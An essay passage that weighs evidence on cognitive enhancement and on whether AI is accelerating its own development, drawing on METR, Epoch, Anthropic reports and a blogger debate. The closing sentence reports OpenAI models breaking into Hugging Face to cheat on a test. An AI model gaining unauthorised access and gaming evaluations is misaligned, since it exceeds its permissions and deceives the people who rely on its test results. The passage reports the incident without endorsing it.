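Stimulants are the easiest of the three to test against a placebo. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) combined the results of trials in people who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil by 0.12. Amphetamine had no reliable effect. The gain from methylphenidate would move an average person to about the 58th percentile, and the gain from modafinil to about the 55th. On an IQ test, these gains would be about 3 and 2 points, though most of the trials measured narrower abilities such as recall and attention.

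Doing better on a short test does not necessarily mean solving harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people a puzzle in which they had to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On all three drugs, participants were more motivated but less systematic than on a placebo. They spent more time and tried more combinations, but ended up with less valuable bags.

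A 2017 trial by Franke and colleagues found something similar in 39 chess players. On modafinil, methylphenidate or caffeine, the players thought for longer about their moves and lost more games by running out of time. Over all the games, they scored no better than on a placebo. Modafinil and methylphenidate seemed to help only when the researchers excluded the games lost on time and adjusted for how long the rest had taken. Drugs like these might help more with work that has no deadline, such as some mathematics, than with work that requires quick decisions, such as trading.

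Drugs taken to improve thinking have not led to better ones. Amphetamine went on sale in the 1930s, methylphenidate in the 1950s, and modafinil reached American pharmacies at the end of the 1990s. Modafinil has a smaller average effect than methylphenidate. Even if it helped a chemist find its successor sooner, clinical trials would still make each round of drug development long.

### Hanson's objection and the case for strong amplification

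Robin Hanson, who in 1998 pressed Vinge on what he meant, has a general reason to expect disappointment: people soon use up the easy ways of raising intelligence. Schooling, better food and writing, for example, came long before electrodes. Thorstad makes a similar point about research.

The formula for embryo selection shows diminishing returns. The best of ten embryos is 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and adding 990 more embryos raises that by only 1.70. Doubling the gain by improving the score instead would require the score to explain four times as much of the variance. The history of stimulants suggests the same pattern, but the evidence is weak because it covers only three drugs.

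The best reply comes from genetics. The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014) that ordinary people carry only a fraction of the variants that raise intelligence, so intelligence could still rise enormously. Suppose that 10,000 variants each raise intelligence by the same small amount, and that each person has an independent 50% chance of inheriting each one. The average person would have 5,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average, while the highest of the eight billion people alive would be only a little over six.

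We should not take the figure of 100 standard deviations literally. The coin example assumes that effects keep adding up far outside the measured range, and an IQ of 1,600 has no clear meaning, since IQ tests compare people with other people. But even a tenth of that distance would be far beyond anyone in history. Hanson's argument shows that one method runs into diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that all methods soon will. Iterated selection avoids the problem of the 990 extra embryos, because each round reshuffles the variants selected in the previous round.

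Plant breeders have tested how long such gains can last. In 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the oil content of its kernels, which was then under 5%. After about a hundred generations, it had reached roughly 20%, well outside the range of the original plants, and was still rising. This is good evidence that selection on many small variants can keep working for a very long time. But a hundred generations take about a century in maize and about 2,500 years in humans. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* adds that breeders can choose parents from a huge population and control the conditions in which the offspring grow, neither of which parents at a fertility clinic can do.

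## The proposal applied to machine intelligence

If intelligence can quickly improve itself anywhere, it will be in machines, because new generations of them can be produced faster. A new generation takes a year in maize breeding and about twenty-five years in people. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

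Two of the six questions are easy to answer. The intelligence belongs to language models from a handful of companies and to the researchers who work with them. The technology is machine learning, run on a growing stock of chips. The answers to the other four depend on which measure we choose. One measure is the length of the tasks AI can finish, another combines its results on many tests, and a newer group tracks its contribution to AI research.

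### The length of the tasks AI can finish

AI systems soon get nearly full marks on any one test, and nobody can compare those marks with scores on the harder test that replaces it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, got around this problem. METR rates each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Its first collection of tasks ranged from programming steps that take a second to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

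METR then works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model that completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks has a time horizon of two hours, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The model itself may need only five minutes for a two-hour task. It couldn't replace a worker for two hours, because it fails half of the two-hour tasks and most real work is less clearly defined than the tasks in the test.

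METR first estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the new pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The measured speed therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

The collection can no longer measure the best models reliably. METR said in May 2026 that horizon values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because few of them take a person that long. Once a model completes nearly all the shorter tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of very long ones, and a single extra success can move it by hours. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human time. If three people each attempted fifty 100-hour tasks, they would need 15,000 hours in total, or more than seven working years.

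*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, extrapolates METR's time horizon from the jump in test scores when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It estimates that the horizon doubled 2.86 times in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. METR itself reported only "at least 16 hours". The difference between 16 and 87 hours is about two and a half doublings, or most of a year's progress at the faster pace, so the horizon can no longer show whether progress has sped up.

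### One scale for many tests

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch can tell which of two tests is harder by comparing the scores of several models that have taken both. These comparisons link the tests, so Epoch can place all the models on one scale even though no model has taken every test.

The best score has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by 14 to 15 points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. An estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) implies that doubling the computing used in training adds about 4.5 points, so the yearly rise is about what three doublings would add.

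A steady line could still be consistent with an intelligence explosion, because a point may be worth more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Even if every point raised productivity by the same 9%, gaining 15 points a year would multiply productivity by about 3.6 every year.

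### AI's share in AI research

Other figures relate more directly to self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as much code a day as in earlier years. It says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, Anthropic's researchers must be more than twice as productive as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

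Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls in October, they judged that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier staff survey, METR (2026) had already criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Individual gains also don't necessarily produce an equal gain for the company. If ten researchers each prepare experiments ten times as fast but share the same chips, most of the experiments will have to wait.

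In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which may be no more accurate than people's ratings of their own contributions. The share can also rise without much progress. If people led the same 100 projects as before and Claude led 35 minor new ones, Claude's share would be 26%, though the important research might be going no faster.

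### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, the company estimated a factor just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A reader told only that the factor was below two might well have imagined a much lower number, such as 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

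The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR spent about eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, and estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could lie between 1.3 and 3. Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index gives a factor of 1.9.

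METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and it guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Anthropic's August statement could therefore have been literally true, though unhelpful.

The factor of 1.9 may not last, because a single unusually good model could produce it. If scores normally rise by 10 points a year and such a model adds a one-time jump of 9 points, they gain 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual amount, and then go back to rising by 10. METR adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison, and that the index may exaggerate the gains because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also thinks the figure could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

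### Three loops and their delays

A doubling of speed answers the fifth question for one company, but not the sixth, which is whether each gain will speed up the next. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which this could happen. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, which produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

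| Loop | Delay in each round | Rough chance that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | About a hundred-thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

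The last column refers to effective compute, which counts a more efficient program as if it were extra chips. The chances apply only if AI has already taken over the work in question, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% if the first two loops run together and 90% if all three do.

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, while twice as many researchers may not find twice as many ideas. Forethought asks whether doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubles its output. For software, it cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of thinking, but the range is 0.4 to 3.6, so output could easily fail to double. For chips, the historical figure is about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of research.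 Thorstad argued against an explosion using semiconductor figures with almost the same ratio, about four doublings of effort for more than twenty doublings of the transistors on a chip.

These delays limit how sudden an explosion can be, but they don't prevent one. Forethought thinks effective compute might double about once a day at most, compared with once every three months recently. At one doubling a day, the software loop would exhaust its room for a trillionfold improvement in forty days, less than half the time it takes to train one model. Progress could approach that speed only if the rounds also became far shorter, as Ord's work on generation time suggests.

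The gaps between Anthropic's three internal models suggest that a round takes one or two months, but this could be misleading. A factory may finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build. If Anthropic began training the third model before the second was ready to help design it, the true generation time is longer than the gap between them. The dates when each model started research on its successor would be more informative.

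### Whether the loop can keep itself going

Tom Cunningham of METR had earlier surveyed the subject's vocabulary in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) and found that most of the terms coined for it were never used again. In a July note on the joint paper, METR (2026) explains that he and his co-authors decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" in a technical sense, because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to fully autonomous improvement. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI alone would keep speeding up its own progress even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, a much stricter use than Good's.

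The test involves three steps, and the loop is only as strong as their product:

- How much do the algorithms improve when research effort grows? The paper assumes that both have been tripling every year, so that keeping up the pace through each doubling of the algorithms' efficiency takes a doubling of effort.
- How much more capable does an improvement in the algorithms make AI? If better algorithms count the same as more chips, doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.
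- How much does a more capable AI add to research effort?

If 4.5 more points were enough to double the research effort, AI would supply all the extra effort the next doubling needs, and the loop would sustain itself. On the paper's logarithmic scale, this is about 15% more effort per point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% a point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by about 48% instead of doubling it. People and chips have to make up the difference, or progress slows. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be getting stronger.

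They have some evidence for the second half of that conclusion. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. An average over sixteen points could easily hide a recent rise.

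The calculation is also very sensitive to its assumptions. The engineers' fourfold gain is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker than the figure of 9% a point implies. But the estimate that algorithms improve in step with research effort could be too high or too low. If we replace it with Forethought's range for software, which measures roughly the same thing, the threshold could be anywhere from 4% to 38% a point. At the low end, the loop would already be sustaining itself.

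METR can be right that AI has nearly doubled the pace even if this paper is right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. In the earlier example of a technology in which each improvement leads to 0.6 more, 100 improvements became 250 before the process stopped. In Cunningham's model, 9% a point corresponds to a loop of almost exactly that strength. Such a loop can make progress much faster for as long as people and chips are supplied, but it can't continue without them.

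The abstract of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop. It adds that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. For example, the first few rounds at a strength of 1.05 would look much like those at 0.95.

A self-sustaining loop might still run only for a while, because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. If AI makes only some of the steps in training a model cheaper, the other steps soon limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at some parts of the work than others.

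### Two readings of the same figures

Ramez Naam agreed in 2014 to give up the word "singularity", and he was already writing about the subject in concrete terms that year. In *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, Hertling (2014) answered two of his posts and compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of extraterrestrial civilisations by multiplying several uncertain numbers. By 2026, some of the numbers in the AI version had at least rough estimates, which Naam used in his September essay "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?"

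*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's essay, sums up Naam's case in four arguments. First, OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Second, because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last. Third, for the same reason, faster progress will require exponentially more money and computing. Fourth, progress shows no sign of accelerating yet.

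None of these arguments depends on what "singularity" means, and each could be wrong independently of the others. The last has fared worst, because METR's report, published about two months later, found an acceleration by including models that Anthropic had not released. Naam could reply that the report covers one company and may reflect a single jump. His first argument has held up better. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that, based on METR's findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

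The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's report as a sign that an intelligence explosion is starting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that there is no clear bottleneck. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

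Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a step at Mythos and no other change in the rate. He and Naam differ partly about whether the recent scores are a step or the beginning of a steeper line. A few more models should show which, since after a step the scores would go back to rising at the old rate. They also differ about diminishing returns. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next twelve months, which favours Mowshowitz, but it changed its mind about them several times during the study and says it isn't confident.

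The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect the steeper line. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. In both fields, a machine can check many of its answers and practise thousands of times. Patel adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and can work around the clock. An automated researcher working all 168 hours of the week, instead of about 40, would do more than forty times as much as a human one (Patel says roughly fifty).

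But unlike a proof, which needs little except thought, a new training method needs a trial run on expensive chips. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also cites, find that AI progress has sped up but that each further unit of progress requires more research spending. Patel's comparison works best for the parts of AI research that a computer can test cheaply, and nobody outside the companies knows how large those parts are.

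### What the scores leave out

Someone who says that the singularity has begun may mean that progress is faster, that AI can now drive progress alone, or that a mind beyond ours has arrived. We can at least use the figures to separate the first two claims. Progress at Anthropic is probably faster, mostly because of AI, but AI probably still needs people and more chips to drive it. Either statement may be out of date within a year, but we could tell which by checking the figures.

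But outsiders may not be able to check that number, because Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The second is a good reason for anyone who fears an intelligence explosion. This is a problem for the proposal to speak of particular technologies, which assumed that we can check specific claims, because the reasons for secrecy are strongest for the most specific claims.

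All three measures also favour work whose results are easy to judge. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The first could accelerate without the second, so AI might settle old questions in mathematics every week while hospitals and building sites changed slowly. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

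A smooth rise in ability can also have sudden effects. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, points out that businesses tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes useful enough. A court has little use for a translation program that makes a serious mistake in one sentence out of ten, but it might replace its interpreters with a program that makes one in ten thousand. Smith expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within fairly few years even at the present steady pace, so he doubts that the argument about an explosion matters very much. He may underestimate the value of those years to people trying to make AI safe, but he is right that neither the ECI nor the time horizon shows when AI will be good enough for a particular job.

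Measuring how much greater minds can do has almost no bearing on the event horizon claim, which is about what they would do. Someone who extended Epoch's line in January 2026 could have predicted the best score in July fairly well, but not that OpenAI's models would break into Hugging Face that month to cheat on a test.
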